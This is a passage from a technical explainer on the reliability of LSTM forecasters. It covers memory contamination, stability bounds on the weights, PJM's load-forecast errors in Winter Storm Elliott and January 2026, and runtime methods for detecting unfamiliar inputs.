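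One remedy is to collect data under deliberately varied commands. Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023) did this for a car's brake system in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, driving the motor with current steps of random size that each lasted between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Dam operators could vary their gates, within reason, in ordinary weather, but they cannot create a 300-year storm to collect data in.

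### A false reading in the memory

If a false reading adds $d$ to a memory cell and the forget gate keeps a fraction $f$ of the cell at every step, $f^n d$ remains after $n$ steps. The disturbance halves in $\ln 0.5 / \ln f$ steps, which is about 14 steps for a forget gate of 0.95 and about 69 for 0.99. In an hourly forecaster, these are about 14 hours and almost three days.

Suppose a faulty gauge at the reservoir reports 60 mm of rain in one hour during dry weather. In the unit whose gate formulas appeared earlier, this adds 0.79 to the memory. If the cell was at zero, the output gate is fully open and the unit's readout weight is 150 m³/s, the forecast rises by 150 × tanh(0.79), or 99 m³/s. Fourteen hours later, with a forget gate of 0.95, it is still 55 m³/s too high. If the dam released whatever inflow the network forecast, this one reading would have lowered the reservoir by almost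 2 m over those 14 hours.

This calculation leaves out the hidden state, which feeds back into every gate and into the cell input at the next step. Feedback can shorten a disturbance or prolong it, and strong feedback can make it permanent. Suppose a unit has a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, an output gate of 1 and a cell input of $\tanh(h)$, where $h$ is the unit's previous hidden state. A cell that starts at zero remains at zero until it is disturbed, but after a small positive disturbance it climbs to about 3.8 and stays there, because each step then adds 0.38, as much as the forget gate removes.

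Operators can clear a contaminated memory by correcting the false reading and running the network again over the stored measurements. This takes little computation, but someone first has to identify the false reading.

A controller can also contaminate the memory by itself. In model predictive control, every command sequence it tries would alter the cell state unless the software kept the trials separate. Guevara Garban and colleagues had a similar problem, because engineering software tries several strains before it accepts one. Their program calculates each trial from the stored memory and updates that memory only once the strain has moved a set distance from the last accepted value. When they divided the same loading paths into 100,000 times as many steps, the error rose only from 1.68 to 1.95 percent.

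### Recovery time

In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) measure this lingering effect as a recovery time that engineers can specify. They compare two runs of the same network, one with normal inputs and one with a burst of abnormal inputs, after which both runs receive the same inputs. The recovery time is the number of steps until the two outputs come within a chosen tolerance and stay there. For the false 60 mm reading and a tolerance of 10 m³/s, it is about 49 hours with a forget gate of 0.95 and about 246 hours, more than ten days, with 0.99.

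A measured recovery time applies only to the disturbance tested, and recovery from another might take longer, so Yoshihara and colleagues derived an upper bound on recovery time from the weights alone. In outline, they take the largest difference that could exist between two memories and calculate a factor by which it shrinks at each step. The bound is the number of steps after which the remaining difference is too small for the readout to turn into an error above the tolerance. The method gives a bound only if the factor is below 1.

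The first version of this calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden state can take any value between −1 and 1. The weights usually confine it to a smaller range. Using that range lowers the limits on the gates, and the lower limits narrow the range again. The researchers repeated this tightening 20 times on 20 LSTMs with random weights. The shrinking factor fell by 32 percent on average, and the guarantee then covered all 20 networks.

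They then trained LSTMs to predict the water level in a pair of connected tanks, a standard test problem, and penalised weights that made recovery slow. As they demanded faster recovery, recovery time fell but prediction error rose. Tightening the bound helped much less with these trained networks than it had with random weights.

They expect accuracy to drop more and the bound to be looser in tasks that depend on long memory. River forecasting is such a task. A network whose memory of a false reading fades by half in 14 hours may also lose half its memory of last night's real rain.

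### Conditions on the weights

The bound depends on input-to-state stability, a property from control theory. A system has this property if bounded inputs keep its state bounded and the influence of the starting state on that bound dies away. An LSTM's state consists of its cell state and hidden state. Input-to-state stability alone does not guarantee recovery, because two runs with the same inputs could settle in different states, both within the bound.

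Incremental input-to-state stability compares two runs directly. If $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the states of the two runs at step $t$, it requires

$$\|s_t - s'_t\| \le \beta(\|s_0 - s'_0\|, t) + \gamma(D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the largest difference between their inputs so far. The function $\beta$ shrinks to zero as time passes, and $\gamma$ is zero when the inputs are equal. Two runs that receive the same inputs must therefore come together, whatever was in their memories at the start. After a false reading, the clock starts when the inputs agree again.

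Terzi and colleagues, whose LSTM-based controller appeared earlier, derived conditions on the weights for both properties. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, restate the one for ordinary input-to-state stability. In the notation used here, a single-layer LSTM is stable if

$$F + O \cdot I \cdot \|U_g\| < 1.$$

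$F$, $I$ and $O$ are the highest values that the forget, input and output gates can reach for any allowed input, and $\|U_g\|$ is the largest factor by which the table of weights $U_g$ can stretch a hidden state. $F$ limits how much of the old memory stays in the cell, and the second term limits how much returns through the feedback. If their sum is less than 1, the old memory has to fade. The unit that got stuck at 3.8 doesn't meet this condition, because its sum is 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.4.

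Engineers find each gate's limit by multiplying the size of each input weight by the largest allowed input, adding the sizes of the feedback weights and the constant, and putting the sum through the sigmoid. The table shows this calculation for another invented unit with $U_g$ = 0.2. The unit's rain input is scaled so that 60 mm, the highest hourly rainfall on record, counts as 1 and 90 mm counts as 1.5.

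| Gate | Rain weight | Feedback weight plus constant | Limit for rain up to 60 mm | Limit for rain up to 90 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Input | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

For rain up to 60 mm, the sum is 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.996, so the unit just passes. For rain up to 90 mm, the sum is 1.04 and the guarantee no longer holds. These proofs assume that every input stays within a stated range, which engineers often take from the training data. A record storm can exceed that range, and the proof then doesn't apply.

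A network that fails the test may still be stable. De Carli and colleagues derived a simpler condition that leaves out the output gate. The same unit fails this condition, with a score of 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 1.02, even though it passes the older test.

The condition is also difficult to meet when the network has a long memory. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, the second term has to stay below 0.01. The limits on the input and output gates are never below 0.5 in this calculation, so $\|U_g\|$ would have to be below 0.04, which leaves almost no feedback through the cell input. The incremental condition is even stricter because it also includes the weights through which the hidden state affects the gates.

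### The cost in accuracy

Engineers usually enforce these conditions by adding a penalty to the training error whenever the weights break them. The brake study did this with the incremental condition. In a brake-by-wire system, a motor builds the brake pressure, and the driver's command has no direct physical link to it. The researchers trained a small LSTM, with two layers of eight units, to predict the pressure at two points from the position of a piston. On a real test rig, it scored 88.6 percent on a scale where 100 is perfect. A linear model did worse and sometimes predicted negative pressures, which are impossible. The study didn't include an LSTM trained without the penalty, so the result shows that a stable network can be useful but not how enforcing stability affected its accuracy.

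De Carli and colleagues did make that comparison, on an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles. They ran 12 trials lasting 2 to 7.5 hours and kept one for the final test. The LSTM trained for stability predicted the oven's temperatures better than an LSTM with ordinary training, so the stability condition doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy here. A physics-based model with 74 parameters did worse than all the networks. In the example they plot, it was accurate for the first two hours but not after the fan speed changed and bottles began to pass through.

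Besides relying on a single test trial, the comparison may favour the stability-trained LSTM, because the team tuned the layer sizes and learning rate for it and reused them for the ordinary LSTM, which might have done better with its own settings. A benefit is still plausible, because an oven's temperature settles after a disturbance and the penalty steers the network towards models that settle too. The two-tank experiment, where accuracy fell as the required recovery got faster, is a more relevant warning for a basin whose snowpack affects the river months later.

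### Stable and still wrong

Stability limits how long a disturbance lasts and how far the model's state can move, but it does not make the forecast accurate. For example, an LSTM with all its weights set to zero and a bias of 100 m³/s always forecasts 100 m³/s. It passes the stability test and recovers immediately from any false reading, but it would miss every flood.

Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) warn in *LSTM Neural Networks* that a network with guaranteed stability may still generalise badly, and they propose a separate check. They trained a stable LSTM on a simulated plant that neutralises acid, where it scored 98 percent. They then calculated that 2,964 randomly drawn runs would be enough to estimate the range of its outputs. Unless the sample is misleading, which has a one-in-a-million chance, at most 1 percent of further runs drawn in the same way will leave that range. The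 network's range nearly matched the plant's.

This check can expose a network that produces absurd values, but only for the kinds of input that someone thought to test. It cannot catch a wrong but plausible value, such as the earlier forecast of 287 m³/s during a flood of 500 m³/s. Other safeguards, such as fixed limits on the gates and water level, have to protect against such errors.

### A bound on the error after a shift

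A more ambitious approach is to calculate how large the error could become when the inputs change. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, treat a difference between the training data and the data in use (a domain shift) as a disturbance added to the network's inputs. They run the trained LSTM, record how its memory changes and fit a linear system that approximates those changes. Standard control theory gives the largest factor by which a stable linear system can amplify any disturbance. They use this factor and the size of the disturbance to calculate a limit on how much the average error can grow.

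They tested the limit on an LSTM that forecasts a Californian building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the past 96. They added three kinds of artificial disturbance, including random noise and a smoothed mixture of small and large errors. The increase in error never exceeded the limit. An older method gave a looser limit and stopped working for disturbances above about 0.35 kW, whereas theirs worked for disturbances up to about 2.5 kW, the largest tested.

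The limit held, but the forecasts got worse. Under the most extreme shift, the typical error (the root-mean-square error) rose by 2.7 kW. Part of this increase came from random noise that no model could have predicted, because the researchers had added the disturbance to the electricity use being forecast as well as to the network's inputs.

The mathematical guarantee applies to the linear imitation, and the limit doesn't account for the difference between the imitation and the real LSTM. Termehchi and colleagues also assume that the imitation is stable, reasoning that a well-trained network should be. The user must supply both the size of the input shift and the amount by which the true outcome changes. These two amounts are equal for a building whose future electricity use is a later part of the same series, but in a record storm the operator is trying to find out how much the river will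 change.

They also propose a correction that feeds the LSTM's memory back into its input to cancel disturbances without retraining. It cut the mean squared error by 75 percent for disturbances of a fixed size and by 59 percent for random ones. In this test the true outcome stayed the same while the inputs changed, as happens when a sensor is faulty. Such a correction would help if a broken gauge at the reservoir reported 90 mm of rain, but it would damp the forecast's response to the storm if that much rain had really fallen.

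## What happened when power-grid forecasts met unfamiliar weather?

In December 2022, a sudden freeze hit the eastern United States on a holiday weekend, and most grid operators in its path forecast far too little demand for electricity. PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US grid, underestimated the peak by about 7 percent on two days in a row. That error used up part of its spare capacity, and failures at power stations used up about twice as much. In January 2026, PJM overestimated demand by a similar margin, largely because the weather forecasts used in its models were too cold.

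### Why a grid operator needs a forecast

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at each moment, which grid operators call the load. Some gas turbines can start at short notice, but other stations need a day or two, so the operator has to decide in advance which ones to have ready. It may have to cut customers off if it chooses too few, and choosing too many wastes money.

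PJM serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC (Robinson, 2023, *Reliability, Reliability, Reliability!!!*). According to its forecasting overview (PJM, 2023), PJM uses its load forecast for several tasks, including choosing stations for the next day and deciding which ones may shut down for maintenance. The software that balances generation against load also uses a five-minute version, so part of this control loop acts on the forecast directly.

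### How PJM makes its forecast

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how PJM forecasts load. Three companies supply hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, and PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have performed better. A set of models trained on three years of past data then forecasts load from the averaged weather forecast, the day of the week and any holiday.

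The overview describes eight of these models. Four are neural networks, including two designed for sudden changes in the weather. Two search the records for past days with similar weather, and one of them gives the operator a list to choose from. The last two take a weighted average of several forecasts. The forecasts cover the next seven days, and PJM updates them every hour.

Support staff then compare recent forecasts with the actual load, consider each model's known biases and recommend changes to the result. They agree on the final forecast with the dispatchers, who direct the power stations from the control room and keep modifying the forecast during their shifts. Holidays get extra attention because closed schools and offices make the models less accurate. At least two days ahead, staff look up the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years and calculate corrections.

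Power-grid forecasts usually work well. Many grid operators aim to keep the error within 3 percent, and PJM's forecast of the daily peak missed that target only once between 1 and 23 December 2022.

### Winter Storm Elliott

On 19 December, four days before the storm reached PJM's area, PJM's forecasters emailed the dispatchers to warn of a blizzard and extreme cold. It was harder to predict how much electricity people would use in such weather.

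On 23 December, the temperature in some places fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous record for PJM's area was a drop of 22 °F (12 °C) in 2014. The training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and contained no cold this severe. The storm also came on the Friday before a Christmas weekend. The data covered only three Christmases, none of which had Christmas Eve on a Saturday, as last happened in 2016.

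These are PJM's figures for the two days:

| | 23 December | 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (MW) | 126,968 | 121,723 |
| Actual peak (MW) | 136,010 | 131,113 |
| Shortfall in the forecast (MW) | 9,042 | 9,390 |
| Error as a share of the actual peak | 6.6% | 7.2% |

The actual peaks include electricity that customers would have used if PJM had not asked them to cut back. S&P Global reported different figures earlier, in April 2023, with a peak of about 140,500 MW for 23 December and errors of 8 and 9 percent for the two days. PJM's report is also not entirely consistent. One passage puts the evening peak on 24 December at about 136,000 MW, which would raise that day's error to 10.5 percent.

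The peak load on 23 December almost equalled the peak planners had expected for a typical winter, and it was not among PJM's ten highest winter days. Demand on PJM's grid usually goes higher in summer, so a ceiling on the models' output, like the one described earlier for LSTMs, probably didn't cause the forecast error. No one would have found a forecast of 127,000 MW suspicious, either.

Forecasting was difficult because cold weather raises demand, a holiday usually lowers it, and the models had very little data on days when both effects were strong. Searching for similar past days can't help much when there are none, because the search still returns the nearest match, however poor.

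Extreme cold also changes how heating uses electricity. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards, describes two changes. Heaters run constantly after a rapid drop in temperature instead of switching on and off. In very cold weather, homes with heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, which needs so much more power that their hourly demand at −10 °F (−23 °C) can be four times their demand at freezing point. A model fitted to milder winters would underestimate this rise.

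PJM attributed its forecast error to unfamiliar cold together with a holiday. It also checked whether a recent shift to electric heating could explain the error, and found no sign of a large shift. PJM's explanation fits the evidence, although it comes from the organisation that made the forecast.

### Adjustments in both directions

Human adjustments improved the forecast for one day and probably worsened it for the next. On 22 December, forecasters and dispatchers raised the next day's peak forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which closed only about a fifth of the gap to the actual peak.

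The preliminary forecast for 24 December was 124,000 MW. When staff reviewed it on the 23rd, load was running below that day's forecast. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and that the effect would continue. They therefore lowered the forecast for the 24th by almost 2,300 MW, to 121,723 MW. By the evening of the 23rd, load had climbed far above that day's forecast. If staff had kept the preliminary forecast for the 24th, the error would have been about a quarter smaller.

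PJM's forecasters reached a reasonable conclusion given what they knew. In earlier years they had tended to forecast too much demand over the winter holidays, and they had changed their methods to correct for this. Those corrections may have lowered the forecasts when they needed to be higher. PJM does not give the size of the corrections, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the error. Still, the case shows a weakness in using a model's past errors to correct it, because the corrections are based on the same few holidays as the model.

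### Forecast error and generator failures

PJM entered 23 December expecting about 158,000 MW of capacity, which seemed ample. A rough calculation shows how most of the margin disappeared by the evening:

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Capacity expected | 158,000 |
| Forecast peak | 127,000 |
| Planned margin | 31,000 |
| Demand above the forecast | −9,000 |
| Growth in power-station outages, 5 a.m. to 6 p.m. | −20,000 |
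| Remaining margin | 2,000 |

The calculation combines figures from different hours and leaves out exports to neighbouring grids, but it gives a fair idea of the proportions. PJM came close to a shortage only because the forecast error and the outages coincided. It would have had about 22,000 MW to spare with the forecast error alone, and about 11,000 MW with the outages alone.

The outages kept growing overnight. By the morning of 24 December, about 47,000 MW was unavailable, and 24 percent of PJM's generating capacity had failed, compared with a normal winter rate of about 4.7 percent. Around 70 percent of the failed capacity was gas-fired. In 92 percent of cases, PJM learned of a failure less than an hour beforehand or after it had happened. PJM's estimate of its supply was therefore much less accurate than its forecast of demand.

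The two problems may have been partly connected. Across the region, many gas-fired stations could not run because they had not bought fuel in advance, and no gas was left to buy by the time grid operators called on them. A higher load forecast might have led PJM to call on more of them earlier. However, mechanical faults and freezing caused more of PJM's gas-fired outages than fuel shortages did.

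PJM first used its synchronized reserves, mostly stations already running that can quickly raise their output. It called on them five times in two days, each time for more than ten minutes. Only about a third of such calls since the start of 2021 had lasted that long. Late in the afternoon of 23 December, PJM also began to cut exports. By about 5:30 p.m., generation was almost 3,000 MW short of what the grid needed, and PJM declared an emergency.

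The emergency allowed PJM to order stations to run above their normal maximum, which added about 2,300 MW that evening and 2,800 MW the next day. PJM also called on demand response, in which customers agree to use less electricity on request. The companies that manage these customers had estimated a reduction of 4,336 MW, but PJM got only about 1,100 MW. The next morning it expected about 7,400 MW and got about 2,400 MW. These estimates were also forecasts, and they were wrong by a much larger proportion than the load forecast.

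Load usually drops after midnight, and PJM uses the spare power to pump water uphill, which drives turbines during the morning peak. But on 24 December, the lowest overnight load was higher than the highest load on any 24 December in the previous ten years, and much higher than forecast. PJM couldn't refill the reservoirs, so it had very little pumped-storage power for the morning. At 7:30 a.m. it told the companies that own its transmission lines to be ready to cut customers off.

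PJM didn't have to cut off demand in the end, but some of its neighbours did, including two Duke Energy grids in the Carolinas that lost imports when PJM reduced its exports. In total, grid operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand, the largest controlled cut ever on the eastern US grid.

A better load forecast would have given PJM more options. By the evening of 23 December, it was too late to start about 3,000 MW of slow-starting stations. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance that PJM could cancel only with 72 hours' notice. If all of this capacity had worked, it would have covered about half of the forecast error. PJM also did not use the demand response that needs two hours' notice, because it would have arrived after the evening peak.

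### Other operators in the same storm

FERC and NERC examined 64 forecasts that eight grid operators made for 23 and 24 December, one to four days ahead. All but eight were too low. The average error was 9.88 percent, about three times the usual target. Forecasts generally improved as the day approached, so the smaller errors in PJM's one-day forecasts can't be fairly compared with this average, which includes forecasts made up to four days ahead.

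The load forecasts were wrong for several reasons, including unfamiliar weather, errors in the weather forecasts and new customers in some areas. Operators that reran their models with the actual temperatures still got the load wrong, so better weather forecasts would not have been enough. Most of the operators used only three years of data. For one of them, the cold was three standard deviations below its normal December lows.

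S&P Global describes a similar problem at MISO, which runs much of the grid in the Midwest. MISO underestimated peak demand on 23 December by 5.5 percent, and its December records contained no day with temperatures close to those expected.

The best evidence that familiarity mattered comes from New England, where the grid operator, ISO New England, accurately forecast the peak on 24 December. A spokesperson couldn't attribute this to any one reason but noted that New Englanders rely less on electric heating and that the cold there was less unusual, so the models had more relevant history. The operator had more trouble outside the peak hours, when the air was colder than forecast. Despite the accurate peak forecast, the region had an energy emergency that evening, after more than 2,000 MW of generation failed and imports from Quebec fell by over 1,000 MW.

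In Texas, part of the error came from a software problem. The grid operator, ERCOT, forecast a peak of 67,775 MW for 22 December, and the actual peak was 73,658 MW, an error of 8 percent. ERCOT had upgraded its main forecasting system on 6 December, and a spokesperson said the new version subtracted the effect of holidays twice. ERCOT discovered this in the days before the storm.

The software's supplier, Itron, denied that its program was at fault and said that ERCOT used other forecasts during the storm because it hadn't had time to test the upgrade. Whichever account is right, ERCOT's backup system seems to have made the forecast worse. It drew on only one company's weather forecast, and an ERCOT forecaster later said that its errors were larger than the main system's would have been.

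Two smaller operators, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, added a margin to their load forecasts to allow for error, and had the lowest average errors on 24 December. Both still had to cut off some customers during the storm because their power stations failed too. A fixed margin helps only when the forecast is too low.

A team at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, sorts past errors in SPP's forecasts of demand, wind power and power-station outages by the weather in which they occurred. The team uses these errors to estimate how far short of capacity SPP might fall in moderate and severe cases, for each hour of the next seven days. Before Winter Storm Elliott, SPP ordered several thousand megawatts of mostly gas-fired capacity to be ready early, partly so that the stations could buy fuel.

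SPP's peak load forecast was off by 9 percent, worse than PJM's, and SPP struggled twice to maintain its reserves on 23 December, but it didn't have to cut power to any customers. This is some evidence that planning for errors can make up for a poor forecast, although SPP also had strong winds and high wind-power output early in the storm. The method is also limited because there are no past errors to sort for a storm without precedent.

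### January 2026: too much demand

Three years later, PJM made the opposite error. On 22 January 2026, it forecast a peak of 147,000 MW for the morning of 27 January, which would have broken the winter record of about 144,000 MW set a year earlier. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) explains that demand had grown by about 2,000 MW since the record, and that the forecast effective temperature (air temperature adjusted for wind) was 2 °F (1 °C) lower, enough to add about 2,000 MW more.

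The effective temperature was 6 °F (3 °C) higher than forecast. PJM estimates that each degree Fahrenheit changes the load by about 1,000 MW, so the temperature error would account for roughly 6,000 MW of the load error. The hourly load stayed below 140,000 MW throughout the cold spell, so the total load error was at least 7,000 MW. The weather forecasts remained too cold all week, even a day ahead, and were off by 5 °F (3 °C) on 30 January.

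Some of the rest probably came from schools and offices that closed because of snow and ice. PJM must publish its forecast for the next day by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and no common source lists them all. Even with a complete list, PJM would struggle to estimate the effect of closures in megawatts, especially now that many people work from home and use electricity there.

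In this case the models had false or missing information about a fairly familiar situation. The forecast temperatures were only slightly lower than those of the previous winter, so a check for unfamiliar inputs could easily have passed them, though it might have flagged Winter Storm Elliott. More training data on extreme cold would not have corrected the error. PJM needed more accurate weather forecasts and earlier notice of closures.

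Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, give the error in the previous evening's forecast of the peak as 7.65 percent on 27 January and 5.41 percent on 28 January. Over the whole month, the average error was 1.73 percent across all hours and 1.87 percent at the daily peak. The monthly average alone would suggest excellent forecasting, even though the error on the worst day was about four times the average for the daily peak. Alison Silverstein, a consultant and former adviser to regulators, raised the same objection to relying on averages after Winter Storm Elliott, telling S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

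PJM had enough power throughout the cold spell and sold emergency electricity to its neighbours. The consequences were mostly financial. *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026), puts uplift at $805 million over ten days. Uplift is money paid to power stations when market prices don't cover the cost of following PJM's orders. PJM gave those orders partly because of the high load forecast. It also doubted that stations would start in the cold or find gas, and it had to commit many gas-fired stations by the morning of Friday 23 January for the period up to the following Tuesday.

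Romero Luna credits PJM's more conservative approach since Winter Storm Elliott with reducing fuel-related outages, which fell from about 9,500 MW at the storm's peak to about 1,600 MW in January 2026. Gas production also held up much better in January 2026, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to PJM.

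## How can software detect an unfamiliar input while running?

The simplest out-of-distribution detectors check whether each reading falls within the range of past readings. Others measure how far a combination of readings is from past combinations, or track the accuracy of recent forecasts. Conformal methods score how unusual each new input is and rank that score among scores from familiar data, which can limit false alarms to a chosen rate. However, their guarantees usually assume that the order of the data doesn't matter, which isn't true of river and power-grid data.

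### Range and rate-of-change checks

A range check flags any reading outside the range of the training data, so it works only if that data contains no faulty extremes. At the invented reservoir, a single faulty rainfall reading of 200 mm in the training data would raise the upper limit so far that the check would not flag any real storm.

A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it. Its thresholds can come from physical limits as well as past data. The reservoir rises 72 cm in an hour in the worst-case flood at normal release, and falls 54 cm in an hour with no inflow and the gates fully open. A level sensor that reports a jump of 3 m in an hour is therefore almost certainly broken.

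Both checks take a few lines of code, and an operator can see at once why either raised an alarm. They miss a blocked gauge that reports zero rain, and any unusual combination of ordinary values.

Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, studied an LSTM that forecasts how fast a computer processor will carry out instructions. Its average error was 0.4 percent, but some forecasts were off by more than 20 percent. They took the worst 1 percent of the test forecasts and compared each input behind them with the training data. All eight inputs had a different distribution in the bad cases, but the values overlapped so much that no threshold on a single input could reliably separate the bad forecasts from the good ones. A detector for this model therefore has to consider the inputs together.

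### Distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data. It allows for how much each reading normally varies and for which readings tend to rise and fall together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of readings, $\mu$ is the list of their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of readings varies together. With only two readings, the formula becomes

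$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the readings exceed their averages, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them.

Suppose that March days at the reservoir have an average temperature of 2 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and an average snow depth of 60 cm with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Warm days usually have little snow, so the correlation is −0.8. One day the temperature is 8 °C and the snow is 90 cm deep. Each reading is 1.5 standard deviations above its average. If the readings follow a bell curve, about one March day in 15 is at least that warm, and about as many have at least that much snow. For the pair, however, $D^2$ = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5, so the distance is 4.7. Only about one day in 77,000 would be at least that far from the average. If the snow were 30 cm deep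 on the same warm day, the distance would be 1.6, which is ordinary.

The method treats the training data as a single cluster around one average. If the data contain only summer and winter days, a reading halfway between the two groups will be close to that average even though the data include no such day. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example avoids this problem.

*Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Dinh and Bao, 2023) applies LADDR, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time, to a reactor model. The method, from Idaho National Laboratory and North Carolina State University, gives each prediction a reliability score of $e^{-2D}$, where $D$ is the scaled distance from the input to the nearest training example. An exact match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. For each variable, engineers choose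 the distance from a training example at which the score drops to 0.2.

The researchers tested LADDR on a neural network that predicts the highest fuel temperature in a simulated sodium-cooled reactor after one of its two pumps slows down. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10 °C, and deliberately made the network perform poorly so that there would be errors to find. LADDR accepted predictions that scored at least 0.5.

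| Test data | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected | Accepted predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns like those in training | 87% | 6% | 4.4% |
| More severe slowdowns | 90% | 36% | 5.5% |

The filter removed most of the errors in both cases, but for the severe slowdowns it also discarded more than a third of the correct predictions. This happened because the severe slowdowns were further from the training data, yet the network was almost as accurate on them (73 percent) as on the familiar ones (76 percent).

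Chen and colleagues tested LADDR on only three variables and designed it for models without memory. An LSTM's forecast depends on its cell state as well as the current reading, so the same reading can be safe at one moment and misleading at another. The distance between new and old inputs also becomes less informative when a model takes in hundreds of readings at once, because every new input is then far from every old one.

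### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers train it on familiar data until the rebuilt version closely matches the original. Because the list is short, the network has to rely on regularities in the data, such as the river rising a few hours after rain. An input that breaks these regularities usually comes out distorted, and the size of the distortion serves as a score of how unfamiliar the input is.

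An autoencoder can catch the blocked rain gauge, because a rising river with no rain doesn't fit the pattern it learned. It can also handle inputs with hundreds of readings, and it doesn't have to store the training data. But its training doesn't force it to do badly on unfamiliar inputs, so it may rebuild some of them very well. It may also distort harmless inputs that are merely new.

Software can use the short list of numbers directly to set an error margin for each forecast. Sanad and colleagues sorted the compressed versions of their processor data into 32 clusters and recorded how large the LSTM's errors had been in each. When a new input arrives, their software finds the most likely cluster and attaches that cluster's error margin to the forecast. At the reservoir, the margin might be narrow in dry weather and wide during snowmelt. In their tests on unseen programs, about 94 percent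 of the errors stayed within the margins, which were about 17 percent narrower than a single margin for all inputs. But the software assigns every input to a cluster, even if the input resembles none of them, so it could give a record storm the error margin of an ordinary one.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often on the same data but with different random starting weights. Their forecasts tend to be similar where the training data determine the answer. On other inputs the forecasts may differ, so a wide spread can serve as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. An ensemble is easy to set up, and its average forecast is often more accurate than any single model's.

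The models can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose five LSTMs at the reservoir forecast 279, 284, 287, 290 and 295 m³/s during the flood of 500 m³/s. They differ by only 16 m³/s, but even the highest is 205 m³/s too low. Shared errors like these are quite likely when all five models have the same saturating design and learned from the same modest floods.

*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) examines LSTM ensembles for river flow and distinguishes between using the ensemble's spread to rank forecasts by likely error and using it to estimate the size of the error. It concludes that the spread gets the ranking right but the size wrong, and that it "fails silently at streamflow extremes". An operator could therefore use the spread to decide which forecasts to check first, but not how much room to leave in the reservoir.

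The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California also warns that low uncertainty may not mean low risk. PAGER, a method the laboratory developed with outside collaborators, supplements the uncertainty estimate with a score for how poorly an input fits the patterns in the training data. Researchers at the laboratory are starting to use PAGER in large physics simulations where a learned model replaces some of the slow calculations. If PAGER detects a failure, the software returns to the full physics code.

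### Recent forecast errors

Software can also compare each forecast with what then happened. A common way to do this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \delta)$$

Here $e_t$ is the size of the latest error and $\delta$ is an allowance for ordinary error. The sum stays near zero while forecasts are good and climbs when they are persistently bad.

Suppose the reservoir's hourly forecasts are usually off by 10 m³/s, the allowance is 15 and the alarm threshold is 60. A wildfire then strips the hills of vegetation, and in the next storm every forecast is 40 m³/s too low. The sum rises by 25 each hour (40 minus the allowance of 15) and passes the threshold in the third hour. By then, the unforecast water has raised the reservoir by 22 cm.

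This check can catch such a change, which the input checks would miss, but only once the outcome is known, which takes ten days for a forecast made ten days ahead. Recent errors can also mislead, as PJM's staff found when they lowered a forecast during Winter Storm Elliott.

### Turning a score into a p-value

Each of these methods produces a score in its own units, and it is hard to know where to set the threshold. Conformal detection solves this by comparing the new score with scores from familiar data:

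1. Set aside part of the familiar data as calibration examples and fit the detector on the rest.
2. Calculate the score of each of the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Calculate the score of the new input, and count the calibration scores that are at least as high. Call this number $k$.
4. Calculate the p-value, $p = (k+1)/(n+1)$, and raise an alarm if it is at or below a chosen level.

Suppose the reservoir's engineers have set aside 199 March days for calibration and use the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The warm day with deep snow has a distance of 4.7, which is higher than that of any calibration day, so $p$ = (0 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.005, the lowest value that 199 examples can give. If 57 calibration days have a distance at least as high as that of the warm day with little snow, that day's p-value is (57 + 1) / 200 = 0.29.

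With an alarm level of 0.02, the false alarm rate is at most 2 percent. If the new day comes from the same distribution as the calibration days, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so it has a 2 percent chance of being in the top four. This holds for any score and any data distribution, as long as the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

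The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed unfamiliar inputs. A random number used as the score would also give false alarms 2 percent of the time, and it would miss 98 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. The p-value is also not the probability that the forecast is wrong.

### Accumulating evidence over time

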